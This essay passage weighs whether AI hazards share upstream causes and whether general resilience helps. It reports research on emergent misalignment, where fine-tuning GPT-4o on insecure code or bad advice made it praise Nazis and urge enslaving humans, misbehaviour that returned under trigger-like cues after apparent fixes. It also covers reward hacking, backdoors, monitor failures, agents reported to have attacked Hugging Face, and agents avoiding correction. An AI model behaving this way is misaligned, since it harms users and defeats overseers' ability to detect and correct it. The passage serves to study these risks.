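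A category label such as "misuse" is not a shared cause either, because no single measure would remove everything it covers. A government would have to restrict chemicals to stop someone from making a nerve agent, while a bank would have to check payments to stop a forged invoice from being paid.

Safety engineers use a looser idea, the risk source. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and places risk sources "causally upstream of harms". A source that can lead to only one harm still counts. Gipiškis and colleagues intend their catalogue as a checklist for developers and warn that it is not exhaustive.

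One entry comes close to passing the stricter test. Developers train models on more web text than they can filter well, which lets in toxic material, deliberately poisoned examples and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Better filtering would reduce all three. Other entries only describe ways a safeguard can fall short. If a missing safeguard counts as a cause, every hazard has the same cause, and the idea of shared causes is no longer useful.

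### Four candidate causes and six hazards

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety trace catastrophic risk to four sources:

- malicious use, where people intend the harm
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems
- organisational risks, where complex systems and human error cause accidents
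- rogue AIs, where the trouble comes from the system's own goals

The remedies also differ. They include restricted access and legal liability for malicious use, regulation and international coordination for the AI race, audits for organisations, and technical research for rogue AIs.

The AI race is the closest to an upstream cause. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that imperfectly controlled agents are easier to build than well-controlled ones, and that competitors will be tempted to deploy them anyway. Slowing the race should therefore reduce the risk of both rogue AIs and accidents at companies that neglect safety. "Malicious use" is mostly a label for a group of hazards rather than a shared cause. "Rogue AIs" is partly such a label too, but one cause of them, reward hacking, is fairly specific. For example, in 2016 an OpenAI agent learning to play a boat-racing game found that it could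 score more by circling three targets forever than by finishing the race.

The grid below lists four candidate causes against six hazards. "Yes" means removing the cause would probably reduce the hazard a lot, and "partly" means it would help somewhat. "Wide access" means access to dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits, rather than to chatbots in general. The entries are judgements based on the cases and tests described so far.

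| Hazard | Unreliable alignment | Wide access to capability | Competitive pressure | Weak detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen made with AI help | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Criminal hacking | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Agents that cheat or escape | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Sycophancy and delusions | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| False intelligence reports | No | No | Partly | Yes |
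| AI-enabled dictatorship | No | No, restricting access could make it worse | Could go either way | No |

Unreliable alignment and wide access mostly contribute to different hazards. Better alignment would have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, but restricting public access would not have, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. Restricting access would help against a terrorist, while better alignment would help only if it made the model reliably refuse to assist. The entry on restricting access and dictatorship reflects Barak's worry about concentrated power.

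Weak detection contributes to the most hazards, but it is mostly a shared label for separate problems. Screening DNA orders, scanning for malware, monitoring agents and testing a chatbot for flattery are different jobs, and doing one well does little for the others. Competition contributes to almost every hazard but is rarely the deciding factor.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 of 1,781 documents found in academic databases and lists 13 kinds of large-scale risk and 50 sources of risk. This longer list doesn't settle whether the risks share a few upstream causes. Some sources are closely related, such as "dangerous development races", "geopolitical competition for superiority" and "winner-take-all dynamics", which are all forms of competitive pressure. By a rough sorting, about 15 of the 50 fit under the four causes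 in the grid. The rest range from energy-hungry data processing to the exploitation of workers who label data.

Uuk and his co-authors list risks and sources in separate tables. They do not show which sources contribute to which risks or take a position on whether any of them is plausible. They conclude that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, as climate change does. That is evidence against a single upstream cause, although a risk with several sources may still share one of them with other risks.

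### The same remedies for different risks

If hazards shared causes, the same measures should help against several of them. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate how well 27 measures that AI developers could take would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. For each measure, the percentages below are the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would work.

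| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62% | 87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
| Outside review of a company's tests | 63% | 83% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

At least five measures therefore had more than 60% agreement for every risk. The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and the first three in the table again ranked near the top. Support for filtering varied much more between risks, which is unsurprising because a filter can recognise a request for a viral genome more easily than a slow loss of trust in elections.

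This is good evidence that experts see some measures as broadly useful, but weak evidence that the hazards share causes. A smoke alarm helps whether a fire began with a cigarette or a faulty wire. Incident reporting and audits likewise detect many kinds of problems without removing their causes.

The survey also measured opinions about effects rather than the effects themselves. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed it. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of respondents. The researchers told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Several participants objected that these were very large assumptions.

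### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best evidence that one cause can produce many failures comes from experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and say that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

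*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward gives the model far less information than a written example.

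They then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match something a person can recognise. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

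The researchers changed the feature and observed the effect, so this is evidence of causation, not only correlation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Training it on bad advice, which a villain would give, strengthens the villain character and brings out its other behaviour too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models. After training on harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers. Strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model raised the rate to 62%, and changing single features in models trained on harmful answers could cut it to about 1%. Changing randomly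 chosen features had almost no effect.

But no single feature controlled misalignment. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected for testing produced it. In two of the four models, the features that best induced misalignment did not reliably suppress it. Several internal causes can apparently lead to similar misbehaviour.

### How broad the effect is

A single misalignment score can hide large differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and help with weapons. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice did not score as more misaligned for giving more of it.

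Their score divides the increase in a behaviour by the largest possible increase. If a model discriminated in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour now appears in every answer.

The models' average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The lowest-scoring model may have scored low because the fine-tuning method could not reach much of its unusual architecture. The highest-scoring model also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least, with no model averaging above 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the usual short test, their scores on at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2 in 68% of cases.

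One training fault can affect many behaviours, but how widely it spreads depends on the model and the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found broad but uneven effects, which they could partly predict from the model's internal activity before the faulty training began. The weak effect on help with weapons matters most for this question, because it suggests that even this well-documented cause contributes little to one of the most prominent AI hazards.

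A fault in one reward model could also reach several products. Reward models score other models' answers during training, so their faults shape the models they train. Developers share reward models openly and reuse them across projects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in reward models, with little loss of general ability.

### Removing the cause or hiding it

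Wang and colleagues found the damage surprisingly easy to undo. Training GPT-4o on another 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment to 0.1%, and 120 examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. A little extra training looked like a way to remove an upstream cause.

Later work makes this much less certain. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies: mixing good examples in with the bad, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable. All three could make models look fine on standard questions, but the misbehaviour came back when a question resembled the bad training data.

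In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure code. Under 0.4% of the model's ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones did not fully remove the effect.

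A developer could therefore believe it had removed a cause when it had only stopped seeing the effects. The automated researchers that improved scores on known alignment faults could make the same mistake, since they work from test scores. But Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their tests did not yet show any misbehaviour, so it might serve as an early warning.

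The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. A cause that depends on such superficial details is a poor target for a permanent fix.

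Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no permanent fix exists. They start from a standard result in machine learning, which splits the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors:

gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best settings. Estimation error arises because the training data are a limited sample of the world. Approximation error arises because a model of finite size cannot represent every solution. None of the three can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so a trained model never fully meets its objective. The objective is also an imperfect version of what the developer wanted.

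Maier and colleagues next rely on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. As training pushes harder on an imperfect objective, the result may eventually get worse by the developer's own standards, and nobody can tell in advance when this will happen. A capable agent might also learn to avoid correction, since correction would stop it from scoring well. They conclude that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

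The first step is solid, but it proves only that some gap exists. A small gap can be harmless, since every bridge differs slightly from its ideal design and most bridges stand. The argument depends on the gap becoming dangerous under optimisation pressure. Maier and colleagues call this the plausible default but do not prove it for real systems. If they are right, loss of control has a common cause that better training cannot remove. The only way to address that cause would be to stop optimising at some point, so premise 5 would still hold for anyone unwilling or unable to do that.

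### Memory-safe programming languages

Software security has a clear example of removing an upstream cause. Programmers wrote much of the core of Android, Google's phone operating system, in C and C++, where programs can write past the end of their allotted memory or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers exploit these and several related errors to run their own code. For decades, defenders mostly found and patched such flaws one at a time.

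Rust, a newer language than C and C++, prevents nearly all memory errors. Its compiler rejects some kinds of faulty code, and Rust stops a running program before it reads or writes outside its own memory. Around 2019, Google began to write more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number fell from 223 to fewer than 50. In November 2025, Google reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. Google estimated about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of its older C and C++ code, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust.

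The last figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. Still, the fall is too large for these caveats to explain. Google achieved it without rewriting most of the old code. Most of the benefit came from no longer adding new flaws, because those in old code become rarer as people find and fix them.

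Several conditions made this possible. Memory errors share a precise mechanism, so a language can forbid it without anyone predicting a particular attack. Google controls Android's code and could change how it was written without others' agreement. Rust's compiler also rejects code that breaks the language's rules, except in small sections that programmers mark as exceptions. No comparable check exists for alignment, so developers cannot reliably block the release of misaligned models, because their tests may miss the misalignment.

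Even this success reduced only one family of flaws, memory errors. Google's shares and counts imply that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to more than 100 in 2024. The change was also slow to come. Google made it about three decades after the Morris worm used a memory error to spread across the early internet in 1988.

### Misuse and misalignment

As Nielsen argued, an obedient model is still dangerous if its user intends harm. Alignment research can reduce misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download a model's weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it.

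Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the two problems are separate when they tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general malice. Training on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version. A model can therefore be willing to help with anything without being malicious, and training it to refuse does not protect it from becoming malicious later.

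Premise 5 therefore looks false for some families of hazards but true for the set as a whole. Reliable alignment would reduce several hazards at once, so it is worth a great deal of effort, but it would also give terrorists and dictators a more dependable tool.

### Accidents with many causes

Safety researchers have long doubted that serious accidents have a root cause. The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems contain many small faults at any time, and that a disaster happens only when several of them combine. He thought people name a root cause afterwards mostly because they want something specific to blame.

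The attack on Hugging Face fits this description. It required misaligned agents, faulty tasks, a shared package store and exposed credentials, so calling misalignment the root cause would leave out most of what made the attack possible.

But an accident that needs several causes is easier to prevent, because removing any one of them is enough. Suppose 100 accidents a year each require both a misaligned agent and a monitor that fails to notice it. Halving the number of misaligned agents leaves 50 accidents, and halving the monitor's failures as well leaves 25. Cook's argument is therefore less of a problem for people who look for a condition that many different accidents need than for people who want to fix only one cause.

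Removing one cause of a hazard does little if another can take its place. If a criminal can get an exploit from any of ten models, making one of them safe barely reduces the risk. Attackers can often find substitutes like this, which is another reason to expect upstream remedies to work better against accidents than against misuse.

The British psychologist James Reason took a middle position. His "Swiss cheese" model depicts an accident as a path through holes in successive layers of defence. In 2000 he compared people's mistakes to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats. He recommended draining the swamps where they breed, meaning long-standing conditions such as understaffing and poor equipment, and also building better defences, since no organisation removes all of these conditions.

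### Competition as a cause

Competition may be the broadest of the possible shared causes, but broad causes are harder to remove. Google could choose Android's programming language, whereas no company can end the race between AI developers by itself, and one that slows down alone may lose ground. Ending competition would leave one developer or one state in charge, which is also a hazard.

A narrower remedy changes what competition rewards. Suppose two companies each decide whether to test a model thoroughly before release. If both test, each earns 10. If both skip testing, each earns 6, because accidents put customers off. If only one tests, it earns 5 and its rival earns 12. Each company earns more by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 6 instead of 10.

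A fine of 3 for skipping tests reverses this. Skipping now earns 9 instead of 12 when the rival tests, and 3 instead of 6 when it doesn't, so testing is the better choice in both cases. The companies still compete on everything else. This is roughly why Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend safety regulation and international coordination against the race. The fine works only if somebody can tell whether a company has tested properly and can collect from any serious competitor that hasn't. A national regulator could plausibly do both within its own borders, but no existing body can do both for American and Chinese developers together.

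## What general resilience covers, and the evidence that it works

Better alignment and weaker competition would shrink some AI hazards, but societies would still have to cope with the rest. Premise 4 is that general resilience would reduce the harm, even from hazards that nobody has named. People outside AI make the same case. *Resilience first* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that because specific threats are hard to predict, national security should rest on the ability to prepare, respond and recover. This argument gives a good reason to want general resilience to work, but no evidence that it does.

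### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky framed the choice as one between anticipation and resilience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as a central authority's effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. For example, banning the sale of a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can invent drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience.

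Wildavsky thinks anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much effort to spend, and then act accordingly. A government with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of these five conditions would meet all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reduces the conditions to two: people can predict the danger, and they know what to do about it. If only one of these holds, Wildavsky still favors more resilience and less anticipation, because prevention can do harm and uses money that might have made people safer in other ways.

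The five conditions are stricter than they need to be. A flu vaccine that poorly matches this winter's strain still saves lives. The drug-safety rule that let Frances Kelsey block thalidomide was anticipatory, yet it worked against a danger that nobody had described. Such rules also keep out good drugs, as Wildavsky could reply, but that drawback doesn't show that they fail to protect against unforeseen dangers.

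His idea of resilience also differs from a stockpile because he wanted decentralised trial and error, in which firms and people take small risks and learn from the failures. He thought that a system whose parts never face danger loses the ability to adapt to new dangers. On this view, a government that protected every business from every AI accident would leave the economy less able to handle a large one.

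Short, a sociologist, accepts much of this but objects that the people who benefit from trial and error are often not the ones the errors hurt. He also points out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often through public-health monitoring that an activist government set up in advance. This kind of anticipation makes people better at coping.

Wildavsky made an exception for the worst cases. Ten years before the book, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) argued that when a slight error could spread into catastrophe, a society needs to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

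### Preparing too well for the expected shock

Ecologists developed the distinction between general and specified resilience. Carl Folke and colleagues set it out in a 2010 paper excerpted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*. Specified resilience is defined by the question "resilience of what, to what?", while general resilience specifies neither the system nor the threat. Folke and colleagues warn that improving one can reduce the other. European travel, for example, had come to depend on increasingly good air links, while international trains and ships received less attention. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010, its ash grounded most of Europe's flights for days.

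The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle used their theory of highly optimised tolerance to explain how this can happen. In one of their models, sparks fall more often in some parts of a forest than in others. The forest's designer gets the best average yield by putting most of the firebreaks where sparks are common.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the drawback of tuning firebreaks to the expected fires. A strip of forest is 1,000 metres long, and 99% of fires start in its western half. A fire burns everything between two firebreaks, and the owner can build ten. If the owner places one every 50 metres in the west and leaves the eastern half as a single block, the average fire burns 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 500 = 54.5 metres. Ten evenly spaced firebreaks would make eleven blocks, and every fire would burn about 91 metres. But if the pattern changes and half the fires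 start in the east, the average fire burns 275 metres under the tuned layout and still about 91 under the even one. The tuned layout is better only while fewer than about 9% of fires start in the east.

Biologists have looked for the same pattern in living things. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) analysed three computer models of how cells control their division. The fragile points they found included mechanisms targeted by cancer drugs in clinical trials. Someone who wants to break a robust system will look for its fragile points, so a threat list that attackers can read may steer them towards whatever it omits.

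Hazard-specific safeguards reduce general resilience only when they take money, staff or flexibility away from it, as when a company moves its testers from open-ended exploration to biology and hacking. The eastern half of the forest suffers because the owner has a fixed number of firebreaks. Adding ten in the west without removing any from the east would do the east no harm. Folke and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that systems tuned to frequent shocks "necessarily" become fragile to rare ones.

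*General resilience* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) lists nine conditions that support the broader resilience needed for rare or unprecedented shocks: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness (local bodies working within larger ones), monitoring, leadership and trust. Some of these conflict, since openness lets in both help and trouble from elsewhere and modularity keeps both out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends a resilience approach for tightly interdependent systems. Its example is the 2008 financial crisis, when the links between banks that had spread out small losses also spread large ones.

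### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards on models work at the first two stages. Adaptation, as they define it, works at the last three and takes the spread of the technology as given.

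Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to deceive a particular person. AI can automate the tailoring. A company can respond at each of the three stages:

- It can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- It can defend itself against the rest by training staff, flagging suspicious emails and letting very few people open its most sensitive files.
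- It can remedy some of the damage after a theft if it has planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer doesn't know which to trust.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the scheme, adds insurance for people who lose money to such scams. If each of the three stages halves the damage that reaches it, only an eighth remains, even though no single measure is very effective.

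The same account cites road safety as a historical success. Deaths began to fall around 1970, when cars had been common for half a century, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The causes were seatbelts, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Each cycle begins with a threat model, so it mostly produces specified resilience. Only the ability to run the cycle is general, and if a hazard is unforeseen, the cycle can't begin until somebody notices the harm. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage could become permanent in the meantime.

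Their examples do illustrate how measures usually become more general the later they act, because many different causes lead to the same few kinds of damage. A phishing filter works only on phishing, but limiting who can open sensitive files also helps against a stolen password or a bribed employee. Backup power for hospitals, which they list as a remedy for AI-assisted cyberattacks, helps in a snowstorm too.

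### What AI resilience programmes pay for

Zaremba bases the OpenAI Foundation's case for resilience on the history of general-purpose technologies, an argument that applies to unpredictable effects of every kind. But the foundation's programme starts with four named areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Three of these are on most threat lists. Model safety isn't adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it changes the models rather than society.

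The foundation chose these areas because they carry large, near-term risks and its money could have an immediate effect there. It plans to add others. When Zaremba wrote, it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It expects to spend $25 billion in the coming years on resilience and medical research together, though ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* attributes the whole sum to resilience.

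In the biological part of the programme, the foundation gives priority to measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. An air filter removes measles and an engineered virus alike, without anyone having to identify the virus first. Such measures fall between specified and general resilience because they protect against a whole class of shocks. They would help against an unforeseen pathogen but not against an unforeseen financial crash.

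The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats resilience similarly. Most of its examples address a particular hazard, such as hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks or detecting AI-generated content. An exception is building institutions' capacity to respond to novel threats. Premise 4 depends most on this kind of resilience, which is also the hardest to specify in a budget.

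*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further and proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy. It contrasts resilience with the do-nothing approach that governments took to social media. It draws on engineering, psychology and ecology, which define resilience somewhat differently. An engineer usually asks how fast a bridge returns to normal after a storm. An ecologist may ask how much pollution a lake can absorb before it turns into a different kind of lake. The ecologist's question is the useful one if AI removes a whole category of jobs, because getting back to normal may then be impossible.

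### Which measures are general

A measure is general if it would help against harms that its designers never described. Monitoring and early warning usually meet that test only within one class of harm. For example, sequencing the genetic material in sewage can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for, but it cannot detect fraud.

Incident reporting can be more general, depending on what people are asked to report. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air-traffic controllers can report almost any safety concern. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large AI developers to report four defined kinds of "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures somebody. A chatbot that fed its users' delusions would probably not count, so a developer that noticed the problem would have no duty to tell the state.

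Spare capacity helps in many emergencies, unless the same shock destroys it. If a hospital has two generators that each fail 1% of the time, both fail 0.01% of the time if the failures are independent. If one flood can reach both, the chance may be close to 1%. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and its backup generators started as planned. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded most of them. A firm that keeps a second AI supplier as a backup has the same problem if both suppliers build on the same underlying model.

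Many countries have general emergency powers, but governments don't always use them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in almost any serious emergency. For COVID-19, the government instead relied on a 1984 public-health law and a new Coronavirus Act. Regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after 30 days, which makes it awkward to use in a long crisis. The limit is justified, because a government might use such broad powers to stay in office.

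*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants facing an imagined robot insurgency wished they already had rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Tougher infrastructure is the most general of these, while a detailed plan is useful mainly if the crisis resembles the one it was written for. The exercise gives some idea of what officials might want in an AI crisis, but it cannot show that any of these measures would have worked.

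### Planning for all hazards

Emergency managers have worked on the same problem for decades and call their approach "all-hazards planning". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security planned for 15 scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks. Its planners listed the tasks that each would require and grouped the most important into 36 capabilities, such as firefighting and search and rescue. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then examined how many of these capabilities were specific to terrorism. The counts below come from its 2005 report, *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve*.

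| Stage | Useful in all hazards | Specific to terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0 | 5 |
| Protection | 4 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 0 |
| Common to every stage | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 6 |

Bernardi and colleagues' examples follow the same pattern. Preventing an attack takes intelligence about attackers, which is no use against a hurricane, but the work afterwards is much the same whatever happened. Department officials also estimated that about 80% of the tasks would come up whichever scenario occurred. One expert described the Pentagon on 11 September as five familiar jobs at once: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. The rescuers had done nearly all of this work before, even though few people had expected the attack.

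This is the best evidence for premise 4, though it has limits. GAO counted capabilities on a list and did not measure whether they save lives. The 80% figure describes overlap among scenarios that people had already thought of, so it probably overstates the overlap with hazards nobody has foreseen. GAO also interviewed first responders, and 37 of the 54 departments that answered a question about response said that terrorist attacks and other disasters needed mostly similar work. But GAO had not selected the departments at random, and twelve of those it interviewed put radiological and biological attacks among the events for which they were least prepared.

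All 15 scenarios were also sudden events, most of them physical. Responding to an AI agent that corrupts a bank's records would require some of the same capabilities, such as planning and public information, but not search and rescue. Responding to a slow harm, such as widespread dependence on chatbots, might require hardly any of them.

The department's grants did not follow the all-hazards principle. Almost three-quarters of its 2005 grant money for first responders went to three programmes focused on terrorism, and local officials told GAO that they would have preferred equipment they could use in any disaster. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast seven weeks after GAO published its report. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported complaints that federal programmes had neglected floods, the most common natural disaster.

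Katrina doesn't prove that general preparation would have done better. The response was poor even though the federal government already had a national response plan for all hazards and officials had rehearsed a major hurricane hitting New Orleans in 2004.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested preparedness in nearly every country at once. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to handle epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then suffered far more deaths than many countries with lower scores.

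The fullest early comparison, by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for differences such as age, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Some other early studies found that countries with higher scores had more reported deaths.

Later work explained much of this. In 2022 Sofija Markovic and colleagues used overall excess deaths as well as official COVID-19 deaths, and concluded that the apparent harm from being prepared came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in high-scoring countries. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues compared each country's excess deaths with the number expected from its age structure, and found that countries with higher scores had done better by this measure.

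An invented example shows how the adjustment can reverse a ranking. A rich country with an old population reports 200 deaths per 100,000 people, and a poor country with a young population reports 50. But the poor country counted only a third of its deaths, so its true figure is 150. Based on age, the expected figures are 250 for the rich country and 75 for the poor one. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is therefore 200 / 250 = 0.8 in the rich country and 150 / 75 = 2 in the poor one, so the rich country did better even though its reported death rate was four times as high.

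The reanalyses make it likely that preparedness helped, but they don't show by how much. Better-prepared countries are also richer and have better hospitals, and excess deaths in many poor countries are estimates. The United States still doesn't fit the pattern well, since it had the highest score and more than a million deaths. The index also measured preparation for epidemics specifically, so even a strong result would support specified resilience more than general resilience.

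Trust is a better test of premise 4, because nobody builds it for one hazard. Bollyky and colleagues found lower infection rates where more people trusted their government and, especially, one another. If trust caused the difference, raising it to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and 40% for trust between people. In a 2023 study of American states, they also found fewer infections and deaths where people trusted one another more. In Japan, Daniel Aldrich and Yasuyuki Sawada found that coastal towns with stronger social ties lost fewer people in the 2011 tsunami, even after accounting for the height of the wave.

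Encouragingly, trust appears to help in both a pandemic and a tsunami. But these are correlations, and trust tends to go with low inequality and competent government, which might be the actual causes of the better outcomes. Most of the variation in infection rates between countries remained unexplained. Nobody has a reliable way to raise a country's trust to Denmark's level. Trust also helps only if the trusted people are right. Workers who believed official reassurances about asbestos were worse off for it.

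Vaccines give a clearer case of preparation that worked against something new. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an unknown pathogen, to its list of priority diseases for research. Scientists had also spent years developing messenger-RNA vaccines, which they can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and Britain began mass vaccination with a similar vaccine in December 2020. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all types prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. Earlier research on other coronaviruses had helped, so part of this success came from preparing for specified threats. Even so, it shows that people can deliberately include an unknown threat in their planning and prepare usefully for it.

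### Whether anyone can measure it

Critics complain that resilience means whatever its user wants. ITPro asked more than 50 experts about "AI resilience" and found no agreed definition. To a backup team it meant restoring data after an AI agent deleted it, to a security team it meant managing agents as a new kind of user, and to a governance team it meant having proof to show regulators. IRGC (2018), from a Swiss-based foundation that studies risk, describes a sharp rise in the word's use across many disciplines.

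Some of this vagueness is useful. In another passage in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, the ecologists Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax distinguish a precise ecological concept of resilience from a loose one that helps people in different fields talk to each other. But when a government sets a target or a charity awards a grant using the loose concept, nobody can tell whether the money achieved anything.

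Engineers have a more exact measure. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who study earthquakes, proposed adding up the service that a community loses between a shock and full recovery:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

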